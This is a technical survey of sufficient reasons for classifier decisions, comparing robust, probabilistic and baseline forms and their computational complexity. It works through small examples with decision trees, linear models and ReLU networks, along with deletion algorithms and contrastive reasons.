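# Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions: robust, probabilistic and baseline forms, and what each costs to compute

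## Sufficient reasons, three kinds of classifier, and how difficulty is measured

A classifier is a function that takes an input, described by a list of features, and assigns it to one of a fixed number of classes, such as "admit" or "reject". A sufficient reason for a single decision is a set of features whose values in the input are enough to keep that decision the same when the other features change. Sufficient reasons belong to explainable AI, the field that tries to account for what learned models output. Much of the research on them concerns how much computation they require. Checking that a set of features is sufficient can be quick or infeasible, depending on the kind of classifier and how the other features are allowed to vary, and finding a small sufficient set can be harder than checking one.

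*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical journal that lets a machine-learning system accept or reject papers. A rejected author demands an explanation. The editor could reply that the paper has more than 10 pages and a font size below 11pt, and that these two features guarantee rejection whatever the rest of the paper is like. This is a sufficient reason. The editor could instead reply that the paper would have been accepted with a better motivation and two fewer formulas. This is a contrastive reason, a set of features whose change, with all others held fixed, changes the decision.

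Methods such as SHAP instead give every feature a number, its Shapley value, which averages what the feature adds to the output over all the sets of other features it could join. In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) explain that Shapley values divide credit among the features, while searching for a sufficient reason means looking for a small set of features with a guaranteed effect.

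### The definition and its origin in logic

Let f be the classifier, x the input, and S a subset of its n features. The features in S are fixed and the rest are free. Given another input z, the mixed input (x_S; z_S̄) copies x on the fixed features and z on the free ones. S is a sufficient reason for the decision f(x) if f assigns the mixed input the same class as x.

*Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) sorts earlier work by the choice of z. A robust sufficient reason must preserve the decision for every z in a stated domain, a probabilistic one must preserve it with some required probability when z is random, and a baseline one must preserve it when z is a single chosen reference input. All three forms require only that the predicted class stay the same. If a network's confidence in "cat" drops from 99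 percent to 51 percent on the mixed input, and the only other class is "dog", the set still passes.

The robust form came first, and it is the easiest to see in a small case. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, use a toy classifier for college admission with four yes/no features. It admits an applicant who passed the entrance exam and who also meets at least one of three conditions: a previous application, a high GPA, or work experience. Greg passed the exam, has applied before, has work experience, and has a poor GPA. He gets in, and there are two separate sufficient reasons for it:

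- he passed the exam and has applied before;
- he passed the exam and has work experience.

The exam alone is not enough, because the classifier rejects a first-time applicant who passes but has a poor GPA and no work experience. Each of Greg's reasons fixes two features and leaves two free, so it covers 4 of the 16 possible applicants, all of whom get the same decision. People want small reasons because removing a feature doubles the number of applicants covered, provided the remaining features still guarantee the decision.

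The idea comes from Boolean logic. An implicant of a formula is a partial assignment of values that guarantees the formula is true, whatever values the remaining variables take. An implicant is prime if removing any one of its values breaks the guarantee. AI researchers had already used prime implicants to diagnose faulty devices, where they describe which components' health accounts for the observed behavior. *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) states that a prime implicant is a property of the whole classifier, so it explains a decision only if it is also true of the input at hand. The admission classifier has three prime implicants for "admit", one for each condition that can accompany the exam, but only two of them are true of Greg.

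Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, applied this to classifier decisions, under the name PI-explanations. A Bayesian network classifier computes the probability of a class from the features and returns yes when that probability passes a threshold. Shih and colleagues first compiled the classifier into a decision diagram, a graph of simple tests that gives exactly the same answers. They then looked for features that, once fixed, keep the decision the same whatever values the other features take.

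The compiled diagram can be exponentially large, and the method covered only Bayesian networks, so Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, skipped compilation. They encode the model as a set of constraints and use a general-purpose solver to check whether any input agrees with x on the fixed features but gets a different class. If there is none, the set of fixed features is sufficient. This works for any model that can be written as constraints the solver accepts, and the features need not be yes/no. In their small example, the model takes two integers and outputs class 1 unless both are zero or less. For the input (3, 2), each integer alone is a sufficient reason.

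Papers use these terms differently. "Sufficient reason" is Darwiche and Hirth's term, and they apply it only to sufficient sets from which nothing can be removed. Barceló and colleagues apply it to any sufficient set, even one with unnecessary elements. *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (2022) reserves "abductive explanation" for sets that cannot be reduced and uses "weak" for the others. Barceló's usage is more convenient because it lets us discuss checking a set without first reducing it. An irreducible reason is then a sufficient reason with no proper subset that is also a sufficient reason.

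Every decision has at least one sufficient reason, because the set of all n features is always sufficient. If a classifier gives every input the same answer, the empty set is sufficient too. The interesting questions are therefore how small a sufficient reason can be and how to prove that a given set is one.

### Decision trees, linear models and ReLU networks

Barceló and colleagues chose three kinds of classifier that people often cite as the extremes of interpretability, and most theoretical work since has used the same three.

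**A decision tree** is a branching sequence of tests. Each internal node tests one feature, each branch out of it corresponds to one value of that feature, each leaf gives a class, and no path tests the same feature twice. A small example, the three-test tree, tests Z first. It then tests X if Z = 1 or Y if Z = 0, and returns the value of that second feature, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. As a formula, this is (Z and X) or (not Z and Y). The input to explain is X = Y = Z = 1. Its path tests Z and then X, and ends in yes without testing Y.

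Real trees often test numbers, such as age or body mass index, but each tree distinguishes only finitely many kinds of input. *Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) takes a tree with age thresholds at 18 and 40 and divides age into three intervals. Two people in the same interval for every feature follow the same path. This is a large part of why the theory can work with features that are 0 or 1.

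**A linear model**, or perceptron, gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted features, and returns yes if the total reaches a threshold. The four-weight model returns yes when

5x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ + 2x₄ ≥ 6,

where each xᵢ is 0 or 1. The input to explain is (1, 1, 1, 1), with a total of 12, which is twice what it needs. So there is slack, and some features could fall to 0 without harm. Which ones depends on which others fall with them. The first feature has the largest weight, yet 5 on its own misses the threshold, and if the first feature falls to 0 the other three together still reach 7.

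**A ReLU network** stacks many such weighted sums. Each layer takes the outputs h of the previous layer, computes hW + b with a matrix of weights W and a vector of constants b, and replaces every negative result with zero. This last step is the rectified linear unit, relu(t) = max(0, t). A threshold at the end turns the final number into yes or no. A network with no layers between input and output is a linear model.

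One fact about these networks drives most of the bad news about them: they can imitate any Boolean formula. For inputs of 0 or 1, relu(1 − x) is "not x", and relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is "x₁ and x₂". With "not" and "and" one can build everything else. Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate the point with the formula (x₁ and x₂) or (not x₃), and one way to write it as a network is

1 − relu(x₃ − relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1)).

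For the input (1, 1, 1), the inner unit gives 1, the outer unit gives 0, and the result is correctly 1. For (0, 1, 1), the inner unit gives 0, the outer unit gives 1, and the result is 0. Barceló and colleagues prove that the translation is quick for formulas of any size, so a question about ReLU networks is at least as hard as the same question about arbitrary formulas. No comparable result holds for linear models, or for trees of reasonable size.

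### Three tasks

There are three different things one might want to do, and their costs can be very different for the same classifier.

1. Checking: given a set of features, decide whether it is a sufficient reason.
2. Finding an irreducible reason: produce a sufficient set none of whose proper subsets is also sufficient.
3. Finding a smallest reason: produce a sufficient set with the fewest features possible.

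The second task is easily confused with the third. Shih and colleagues introduce their explanations as the "smallest subset" of features that makes the rest irrelevant, although a prime implicant only has to be irreducible. The admission classifier shows the difference. Suppose an applicant failed the exam, has never applied before, has a poor GPA and has no work experience. One sufficient reason for the rejection is the failed exam. Another is the combination of the other three features, which guarantees a rejection even if the applicant passes the exam. Removing any one of the three would remove that guarantee, so the second reason is irreducible even though it is three times as long as the first.

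Ignatiev and colleagues treat smallest reasons as a main goal, but concede that irreducible ones are more relevant in practice because they are much easier to compute. The obvious way to find a smallest reason is to check each set of features in turn, and n features have 2ⁿ sets. That is 16 sets for the four-weight model and about 1.1 trillion for a model with 40 features.

Theorists almost always study a yes/no version of the third task: given the classifier, the input and a number k, is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? This makes the task comparable with others, because the standard classes of difficulty consist of yes/no questions. Very little is lost by the change. Anyone who can find a smallest reason can answer the yes/no version by comparing its size with k, so if the yes/no version is hard, finding is hard too. Conversely, if we ask the yes/no question for k = 0,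 1, 2 and so on, the first yes gives the size of a smallest reason after at most n + 1 questions.

### Guessing, checking all cases, counting

A problem is in the class P if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Here, the size is that of the classifier and the input together. Problems in P are usually treated as feasible. Running any of the three classifiers on one input is well within P.

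Among the classes above P, NP contains the yes-or-no questions where a yes can be checked quickly given the right evidence. The standard example is SAT, which asks whether some assignment of values makes a given Boolean formula true. Finding such an assignment may take a very long time, but checking one is quick. coNP contains questions about whether something holds in all cases, where one counterexample proves that the answer is no. Whether a set of features is a robust sufficient reason is a question of this kind, because a single setting of the free features that flips the decision proves that it is not.

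Solving a problem in Σ₂ᵖ combines the two, guessing a candidate and then checking it against all cases. Formally, Σ₂ᵖ is NP with an oracle for NP, where an oracle is an imaginary subroutine that answers any question from a given class in a single step. A guess can no longer be verified quickly, because verifying it means answering a question about exponentially many cases.

Counting problems have their own complexity classes. #P contains "how many" questions, such as how many assignments make a formula true. PP is the corresponding class of yes/no questions, which *Complexity Results and Approximation Strategies for MAP Explanations* (2011) calls the "decision version" of #P. Its standard problem, MAJSAT, is to decide whether a majority of assignments make a formula true. NP^PP is NP with an oracle for PP, which adds a guess before the counting. Darwiche (2020), in *Three Modern Roles for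 Logic in AI*, gives its standard problem as E-MAJSAT, which is to find values for some of the variables such that most settings of the rest make the formula true. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* points out that SAT and MAJSAT are special cases of E-MAJSAT. The problem is SAT if the guess covers all the variables, since nothing remains to count, and MAJSAT if it covers none.

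Every one of these has a counterpart about sufficient reasons.

| Class | Kind of question | Counterpart for a decision |
|---|---|---|
| P | calculate | Does this one mixed input keep the decision? |
| NP | guess | Does some setting of the free features change the decision? |
| coNP | check all cases | Does every setting of the free features keep the decision? |
| Σ₂ᵖ | guess, then check all cases | Is there a set of at most k features such that every setting of the others keeps the decision? |
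| #P | count | How many settings of the free features keep the decision? |
| PP | count, then compare | Do more than half of the settings keep the decision? |
| NP^PP | guess, then count | Is there a set of at most k features such that more than half of the settings of the others keep the decision? |

The comparison with one half is a convention, and other thresholds behave in much the same way.

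*The Complexity of Plan Existence and Evaluation in Probabilistic Domains* (2013) sets out a chain of inclusions: P lies inside both NP and coNP, both of those lie inside PP, and PP lies inside NP^PP. Σ₂ᵖ contains NP and coNP and lies inside NP^PP. Nobody has proved even that P and NP differ, but complexity theorists strongly believe that they do, and that Σ₂ᵖ is harder than NP. Every claim that a task is "intractable" rests on beliefs of this sort.

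A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time, so a fast method for that problem would give a fast method for all of them. It is complete for the class if it also belongs to the class. The table gives only upper bounds. A question of the form "guess, then check all cases" is no harder than Σ₂ᵖ if the classifier runs in polynomial time, but it may be much easier, because the structure of a tree or a weighted sum can make it unnecessary to check every case. A ReLU network can encode any formula, so it is the obvious candidate for reaching the upper bound.

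Hardness also describes the worst case. If the usual assumptions hold, no polynomial-time method is correct for every classifier of that kind and every input, but the networks people actually train might be far from the worst case. Barceló and colleagues list this among the limitations of their analysis, and Bassan and colleagues note that hardness results do not directly determine how long a heuristic method runs. Ignatiev and colleagues computed small explanations for neural networks on well-known datasets, even though finding a smallest one is Σ₂ᵖ-hard in general. This is some evidence that trained networks can be easier than the worst case, but it is weak evidence about large networks, since Bassan and colleagues class the ones tested as small-scale. A polynomial-time method avoids this uncertainty because its time bound holds for every input.

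## Robust, probabilistic and baseline sufficient reasons

The three forms of sufficient reason differ only in how they treat the free features. This difference determines how much a reason guarantees and how many features it needs. In the four-weight model, the smallest reason for the same decision has two features, one or none, depending on the form and on a choice the user makes within that form.

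### The definitions

Bassan and colleagues state the definitions for a network that takes n numbers and returns c scores, one per class. The predicted class, f(x), is the one with the highest score. As before, S holds the fixed features, S̄ the free ones, and (x_S; z_S̄) is the mixed input. S is a robust sufficient reason if

f(x_S; z_S̄) = f(x) for every z with ‖x − z‖ₚ ≤ ε.

The inputs z that meet this condition form a ball of radius ε around x, and p determines how distance is measured. The distance is the sum of the changes to all features when p = 1, the straight-line distance when p = 2, and the largest change to any one feature when p = ∞. With p = ∞, every free feature can therefore move by up to ε at the same time. The user picks p and ε, or replaces the ball with another domain, such as the set of all possible inputs. Every input in the domain that agrees with x on S is guaranteed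 to get the same class as x. The guarantee does not cover inputs outside the domain, however close they are to it.

S is a probabilistic sufficient reason if

Pr_{z∼D}[f(z) = f(x) | z_S = x_S] ≥ δ.

Here z is a random input from a distribution D, and the condition after the bar restricts z to inputs that agree with x on S. The probability that such an input gets the same class as x must be at least δ. (Bassan and colleagues write the bound as 1 − δ, so their δ is the tolerated failure rate.) The user picks D and δ. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) treats all settings of the free features as equally likely, so the probability is the fraction of those settings that keep the decision. A reason with δ = 0.95 allows exceptions with a total probability of up to 5 percent. It does not identify them, and one of them could differ from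 x in a single feature.

S is a baseline sufficient reason if f(x_S; z_S̄) = f(x) for one particular input z, the baseline, so the guarantee covers only the mixed input (x_S; z_S̄). The user picks z, often an all-black image for image classifiers, usually to represent missing information.

### The four-weight model under each form

The model returns yes when 5x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ + 2x₄ ≥ 6, and the input to explain is (1, 1, 1, 1). All the weights are positive, so the worst case is that every free feature is 0. A set of features is therefore a robust reason over all 16 inputs exactly when its weights add up to at least 6. No single feature is enough, but the pairs {1,2}, {1,3} and {1,4} are, with totals of 8, 7 and 7. The set {2,3,4} also totals 7. It is irreducible because none of its pairs exceeds 5, but it is not a smallest reason.

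Suppose each free feature is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. With only feature 1 fixed, the total is 5 plus whatever the other three features contribute, so it is below 6 only if all three are 0. This happens in one of eight settings, so {1} keeps the decision with probability 7/8, or 0.875, and is a probabilistic reason at δ = 0.8. The empty set does not qualify, because it keeps the decision for only 8 of the 16 inputs. Fixing any other single feature keeps the decision with probability 5/8. If the user raises δ to 0.9, {1} no longer qualifies and the smallest reasons are the same three pairs as before. At δ = 0.5, the empty set is enough.

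Checking a baseline reason takes only one sum. The baseline 0000 gives every free feature its worst value, so it requires the same two features as the robust form. With the baseline 0001, feature 4 contributes 2 whether or not it is in the set, so {1} reaches 7 and is a reason. With 0111, the free features add up to 7 on their own, so the empty set is a reason. The empty set is a reason whenever the baseline already has the same class as x, but it explains nothing.

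| Form | User's choice | Smallest reasons | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | all 16 inputs | {1,2}, {1,3}, {1,4} | 2 |
| Probabilistic | uniform, δ = 0.9 | {1,2}, {1,3}, {1,4} | 2 |
| Probabilistic | uniform, δ = 0.8 | {1} | 1 |
| Probabilistic | uniform, δ = 0.5 | empty set | 0 |
| Baseline | 0000 | {1,2}, {1,3}, {1,4} | 2 |
| Baseline | 0001 | {1} | 1 |
| Baseline | 0111 | empty set | 0 |

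### Which form implies which

A set is a robust reason on a domain if and only if it is a baseline reason for every baseline z in that domain, because the robust condition is the baseline condition with "for every z in the domain" added.

A robust reason S also keeps the decision with probability 1 under any distribution D over the domain. If D can produce an input z that agrees with x on S, then copying the values of x on S into z leaves z unchanged. So z is its own mixed input, and robustness gives f(z) = f(x). S therefore meets every threshold δ.

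A smallest robust reason is therefore at least as large as a smallest probabilistic or baseline reason for the same decision, provided that the distribution and the baseline stay inside the domain.

The converses fail. In the four-weight model, {1} is a baseline reason for 0001 and a probabilistic reason at δ = 0.8, but it is not a robust reason, because the input (1, 0, 0, 0) agrees with x on feature 1 and is classified as no. The two weaker forms do not imply each other either. {1} has probability 7/8 but is not a baseline reason for 0000, and the empty set is a baseline reason for 0111 but has probability only 1/2.

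A robust reason must work for every baseline, so it can be larger than the reason needed for any one of them. For example, the three-test tree returns X if Z = 1 and Y if Z = 0, and the input to explain is X = Y = Z = 1. One feature is enough for any given baseline, since {X} works when the baseline has Z = 1 and {Y} works when it has Z = 0. No single feature works for all eight baselines, so the smallest robust reasons, {X,Z} and {X,Y}, have two features each.

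If the features are independent under D, the probability for a set S is also the chance that S is a baseline reason for a baseline drawn at random from D. In the four-weight model, {1} is a baseline reason for 14 of the 16 baselines, which again gives 7/8.

Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) remark in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that δ = 1 recovers the strict definition, which takes every possible input into account. This is true if D gives every possible input nonzero probability, as the uniform distribution does for yes/no features. It can fail for an empirical distribution, one of the options they study, which treats a dataset as the whole population. Suppose x is the only record in the dataset with an income of exactly 41,350 dollars. Income alone is then a reason with probability 1, because no other record with that income could get a different class. A new applicant with the same income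 might still get a different class.

A robust sufficient reason remains sufficient when we add features to it, but adding features to a probabilistic or baseline reason can make it insufficient.

### All possible inputs, or only those nearby

A robust reason over all possible inputs gives a very different guarantee from one on a small ball, although papers use the same names for both. Ignatiev and colleagues let the free features take any value, while *VeriX* (2022), which explains neural network outputs, lets them change only by a bounded amount. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* that on a bounded domain, the ball covers every input once its radius ε is large enough, so increasing ε gradually turns the local guarantee into the global one.

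*From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives an example with three real-valued features. The classifier returns 1 when 0 < x₁ < 2 and 4x₁ ≥ x₂ + x₃, and the input is (1, 1, 1). If the features can take any real value, the only robust reason is {1,2,3}, because any feature left free can change enough to flip the decision. If the inputs must instead stay within distance 1 of (1, 1, 1), measured as the sum of the absolute changes, {1} is enough, because with x₁ held at 1, 4x₁ stays at 4 and x₂ + x₃ can rise from 2 to at most 3.

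The same arithmetic gives the smallest reason for other radii: the empty set up to ε = 0.5, {1} between 0.5 and 2, and all three features above 2. A larger ball cannot make the smallest reason smaller, since a reason that holds on the larger ball also holds on the smaller one. The size can jump, as it does here from one feature to three when ε passes 2, so a robust reason means little if it is reported without its ε.

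Refaeli and colleagues measured how the range over which features can vary affects the size of reasons, using networks that predict heart disease from 13 features. When continuous features could move by a tenth of a standard deviation, the average reason contained 29 percent of the features. When they could take any value in the range of the training data, it contained 61 percent, or about eight features. These figures come from one dataset with 61 test cases. The study also used a stricter notion of sufficiency, so ordinary robust reasons may be smaller.

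A feature set that keeps the decision within a small ball may not keep it outside. Bassan and colleagues tested feature sets that three existing search methods had found for MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. They first attacked the free pixels, looking for changes of at most 0.12 per pixel that would alter the decision, and about 98 percent of the sets withstood the attack. When they instead set the free pixels to 0, which is black, only 16 to 46 percent of the same sets kept the decision. This is consistent with the implication from robust to baseline reasons, because the all-black image is outside the ball. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, blacking out a white pixel changes it by about 1. The failed attacks are also only evidence of robustness, since another attack might succeed.

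### Strict guarantees and large reasons

Bassan and colleagues recommend the robust form for safety-critical systems, where even one setting that changes the decision may matter. Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, likewise warn that explanations without rigor can have disastrous consequences when a system's decisions affect people. A probability is a weak substitute in these cases because it treats the other features as set by chance, when someone may choose them deliberately. In the four-weight model, {1} preserves the decision in 7 cases out of 8, but someone who controls features 2, 3 and 4 and wants a different decision will set all three to 0.

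The usual complaint about robust reasons is that they are too long. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2021) illustrate this with images in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions*. An adversarial patch is a small pattern that changes a classifier's output when placed in an image. If a patch works in some region, a robust reason cannot leave that whole region free, so it has to cover large parts of the image even when the object is small. I expect this argument to be much weaker when the free pixels can vary only within a small ball, because a patch changes a few pixels by a lot, but such a reason also gives no protection against patches.

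Measured sizes support the complaint, though mostly on small tabular datasets. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) reports that strict reasons for naive Bayes classifiers averaged 12 features on two chess datasets. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) reports that, on the spambase dataset, probabilistic reasons reduced the average from 10 features to 5 while keeping the probability above 0.95. Both papers compare these sizes with the limit of seven items, plus or minus two, that the psychologist George Miller proposed in 1956. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) also cites human cognitive limits as the motive for the probabilistic form. Miller wrote about human information processing in general, so his number is only indirect evidence about how long an explanation can be.

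In theory, a probabilistic reason can be much smaller than any robust one. Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025), in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, construct a linear model with 1,000 yes/no features, in which the first has weight 1,000, the others have weight 1, and the threshold is 1,250. The input is all ones. Every robust reason must contain feature 1, because the others add up to only 999, and it needs 250 more features to reach the threshold, so the smallest has 251 features. But if fair coin flips set the other 999 features, about 500 of them come up 1, twice the 250 needed, so fixing feature 1 alone keeps the decision with probability above 0.999999.

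### Choosing a distribution

That probability depends heavily on how likely each free feature is to be 1. If that likelihood is 1/5 instead of 1/2, only about 200 of the free features are 1 on average, and {1} keeps the decision in fewer than one in a thousand draws. Dependence between features also matters. In the four-weight model, suppose features 2, 3 and 4 always have the same value, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Each feature is still 1 with probability 1/2, but the probability that {1} keeps the decision drops from 7/8 to 1/2.

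Subercaseaux and colleagues describe a bank customer who wants to know why the bank rejected her loan application. A reason with δ = 0.95 tells her that the bank would also reject 95 percent of applicants who share a few of her features. That statement is easy to understand and probably close to what she wanted to know, but it is only true if the distribution D describes real applicants. Their mathematical results use the uniform distribution, so the 95 percent refers to all possible combinations of the other features, including ones that no applicant has.

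Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021) therefore learn D from data in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*. On a dataset of census records with 11 features, strict reasons contained 39 percent of the features on average. With two features (18 percent), the probability of the same decision under the learned distribution averaged 0.95, though it was lower for some decisions.

They also tested Anchors, a method that searches for sufficient sets by sampling variations of the input. They set its threshold to 0.95 and used it to explain a classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 5s. Under the distribution they had learned from the images, its sets kept the decision with an average probability of only 0.66. On the census data, the average was 0.98. So a reason that meets its threshold under one distribution can fall far below it under another, though this does not always happen.

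A learned distribution is an estimate, and the guarantee is no better than that estimate. *Unifying Formal Explanations* notes that approximating the true distribution accurately is often computationally infeasible. Researchers commonly use a fixed dataset instead or assume that the features are independent. A guarantee computed on a fixed dataset doesn't cover people outside it, and assuming independence ignores the kind of dependence that lowered the probability for {1} from 7/8 to 1/2 in the four-weight model.

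Wang and colleagues also object to guarantees based only on the predicted class, arguing that doctors care more about the odds that a patient has cancer than about a yes or no. They search instead for features that keep the classifier's average output high, and prove that this also puts a lower bound on the probability that the decision stays the same. If the classifier predicts yes when its output reaches T, and its output cannot exceed U once the features in S are fixed, then the probability of a yes is greater than (average output − T) / (U − T). With T = 0.5, U = 1 and an average output of 0.9, the decision stays the same with probability above 0.8.

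### Choosing a baseline

A baseline needs no distribution or radius, and checking a set against it takes a single run of the model. The difficulty is finding an input that represents missing information. Bassan and colleagues point out that language models such as BERT have one, the MASK token, which replaces hidden words during training, so the model has learned to treat it as a gap. For MNIST they use the all-black image, which is reasonable because the images have black borders.

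Most data have no comparable baseline. An income of zero is a specific and unusual value, not a missing one, and an average income is also a specific value. In *What to Expect of Classifiers?*, Khosravi, Liang and colleagues (2019) warn that classifiers may behave unexpectedly under some ways of filling in missing values, because classifiers carry assumptions about their training data. Trying several baselines reduces dependence on any one, but Bassan and colleagues consider this impractical for broader domains.

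Even with a natural baseline, a reason can omit features that matter. If x and the baseline agree on a feature, fixing that feature changes nothing, so an irreducible baseline reason never contains it. With an all-black baseline, for example, such a reason never contains a black pixel. Yet when Wang and colleagues explained how their classifier told 3s from 5s, the sets they found included black pixels where the other digit would have had ink.

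## Finding small reasons: deletion, and the link to contrastive reasons

The simplest way to find an irreducible reason is to start with all n features and try to remove them one at a time. Ignatiev and colleagues use this deletion procedure to explain neural networks:

1. Start with the set of all features and pick an order in which to try them.
2. For each feature in turn, check whether the current set would still be a sufficient reason without it. If so, remove the feature. If not, keep it for good.
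3. After the last feature, return the set.

In the four-weight model, with weights 5, 3, 2 and 2, a set is a robust reason for the all-ones input if its weights add up to at least 6. Suppose we start with all four features and try deleting them in the order 1, 2, 3, 4. We can delete feature 1 because the other weights total 7. Deleting feature 2 would then reduce the total to 4, and deleting feature 3 or 4 would reduce it to 5, so we keep all three and get {2,3,4}. In the order 4, 3, 2, 1, we can delete features 4 and 3, which reduces the total to 10 and then 8, but we have to keep features 2 and 1. The result is {1,2}, which has one fewer feature.

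### Why one pass is enough for robust reasons

The procedure tries each feature only once. This is enough for robust reasons, because a feature it had to keep cannot become removable after other features have gone. Robust reasons are monotone, meaning that a sufficient set remains sufficient when we add features to it. If S is a robust reason and S′ contains S, then every input that agrees with x on S′ also agrees with x on S, so it gets the same class as x.

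The set R that the procedure returns is therefore irreducible. R is sufficient because the procedure removes a feature only when the remaining features are sufficient. Suppose some proper subset T of R were also sufficient, and let i be a feature in R but not in T. When the procedure tried removing i, the current set contained all of R, so without i it still contained T. By monotonicity, it was sufficient without i, so the procedure would have removed i. This contradicts the fact that i is in R.

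Deletion takes n checks, so it is fast whenever a single check is fast. A check is fast for decision trees and linear models but not, in the worst case, for ReLU networks. Arenas and colleagues describe a version that goes back to the first feature after every removal, but by the argument above, the extra attempts never succeed.

### The order decides the size

Every irreducible reason R is the result of some deletion order, namely any order that tries the features outside R first. All of those features can be removed, because what remains always contains R, and after that nothing in R can be removed. So some order produces a smallest reason, but there are n! orders and the procedure doesn't show which one to use. In the four-weight model, deletion ends in {2,3,4} exactly when it tries feature 1 first, as 6 of the 24 orders do.

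A bad order can leave far more than one extra feature in the reason. Suppose a classifier returns yes if x₁ = 1 or if all the other features are 1, and the input is all ones. Feature 1 is a sufficient reason on its own, but if deletion tries feature 1 first, it removes it and then has to keep the other n − 1. Bassan and colleagues use the three-feature version of this example to distinguish irreducible reasons from smallest ones.

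In images, the order also affects whether a reason makes sense to a person. Ignatiev and colleagues ran deletion on networks that tell pairs of handwritten digits apart, trying to remove pixels in order from the top left corner to the bottom right. The procedure removed the top of the image and kept the bottom, whatever the digit looked like. The result was correct but gave no reasonable hint of why the network chose that digit. They suggest trying to remove pixels far from the center first, or dark pixels first, since the strokes are light and usually near the center. Both orders are heuristics, and neither guarantees a smaller reason.

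### Deletion fails for probabilistic and baseline reasons

Probabilistic and baseline reasons are not monotone, and the two-ones classifier is a small example of the problem this causes. It has three yes/no features and returns no when exactly two of them are 1, and yes otherwise. The input to explain is (1, 1, 1), which gets a yes.

In the probabilistic form, with δ = 0.6 and all settings of the free features equally likely, deletion cannot remove anything and returns all three features. Fixing all three gives a yes with probability 1. If we free any one of them, it is 0 half the time, which leaves exactly two ones and gives a no, so the probability of a yes drops to 0.5. But the empty set is also a reason at δ = 0.6, because the classifier says yes to 5 of the 8 possible inputs, which keeps the decision with probability 0.625.

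| Fixed features | Probability of a yes | Decision with baseline 000 |
|---|---|---|
| all three | 1 | yes |
| any two | 0.5 | no |
| any one | 0.5 | yes |
| none | 0.625 | yes |

With the baseline 000, deletion again stops at three features, because replacing any one of them by its baseline value leaves two ones and changes the decision. Yet the empty set and every set of one feature are also baseline reasons.

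Fixing a feature at its true value can make the decision less certain. Fixing feature 1 at 1 excludes the four inputs in which it is 0. Three of those four get a yes, so the remaining inputs have a smaller share of yeses than the full set.

Choosing the order of deletion more carefully does not solve the problem. Bassan and colleagues analyze a greedy version, which always removes the feature whose loss lowers the probability least, and prove that it can also miss the irreducible reasons of a single decision. In the two-ones classifier, all three single removals are equally bad, and removing two features at once also gives 0.5. One has to remove all three together, but a procedure that tests every combination of removals must again consider 2ⁿ sets. Arenas and colleagues give a three-feature decision tree with the same pattern and prove that no polynomial-time method finds irreducible probabilistic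 reasons for all decision trees unless P = NP. Monotonicity holds again if one averages the probability over all inputs instead of explaining one.

### Contrastive reasons

Contrastive reasons, such as the journal editor's second reply to the rejected author, have a similar formal definition. A set C is a contrastive reason for f(x) if there is an input z in the domain such that

f(z_C; x_C̄) ≠ f(x).

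The mixed input here takes the features in C from z and the rest from x. One such z is enough, whereas a robust sufficient reason must hold for every z.

In the three-test tree, with the input X = Y = Z = 1, changing X to 0 turns the yes into a no, so {X} is a contrastive reason. Changing only Y has no effect, because the tree does not test Y when Z = 1. Changing only Z has no effect either, because the tree then returns Y, which is 1. Changing both Y and Z gives a no, so {Y,Z} is the other irreducible contrastive reason.

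The name comes from research on how people explain things. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) quotes Hilton's 1990 remark that people explain why an event occurred in one case but not in a contrasting case. *From Contrastive to Abductive Explanations and Back Again* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) points out that the definition above covers only the question "why this class and not any other?" If there are three or more classes and someone asks about a particular alternative, the classifier has to assign that class to the mixed input, which is a stronger requirement.

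Contrastive reasons are closely related to counterfactual explanations, which present a nearby input that gets a different class. As Bassan and colleagues note, the two coincide if distance is the number of features that differ. The features that change in the nearest counterfactual then form a smallest contrastive reason. This set also determines the new values if the features are yes/no, since each can only flip, but not if they have more possible values. If {income} is a contrastive reason for a rejected loan, some other income would have led to approval, but the applicant does not learn whether she needs 500 dollars more or 50,000.

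### The cost of a smallest contrastive reason

Barceló and colleagues ask whether changing at most k features can change the decision. They show that this problem is solvable in polynomial time for decision trees and linear models, and NP-complete for ReLU networks.

For a tree, the algorithm works from the leaves up and computes, for each node, the smallest number of features that must change to get from that node to a leaf with the other class. This number is 0 for a leaf whose class differs from f(x) and infinity for any other leaf. At an internal node, the algorithm adds 0 to the number for the child on the branch that x follows and 1 to the number for the other child, then takes the smaller sum. In the three-test tree, the X node and the Y node each get 1. At the root, staying on the Z = 1 branch and changing X gives 0 + 1, while switching to Z = 0 and changing Y gives 1 + 1. The root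 therefore gets 1, which corresponds to {X}. The sums are correct because no path tests the same feature twice.

In a linear model, each feature contributes separately to the total, so the best features to flip are those that support the decision most. The algorithm first scores each feature. For a yes decision, the score is the feature's weight if the feature is 1 and minus its weight if it is 0. The algorithm then flips the k features with the highest scores, skipping any whose score is not positive. If this does not change the decision, no other choice of k features will. In the four-weight model, flipping feature 1 lowers the total from 12 to 7, which is still a yes. Flipping feature 2 as well lowers it to 4, which is a no, so the smallest contrastive reasons have two features.

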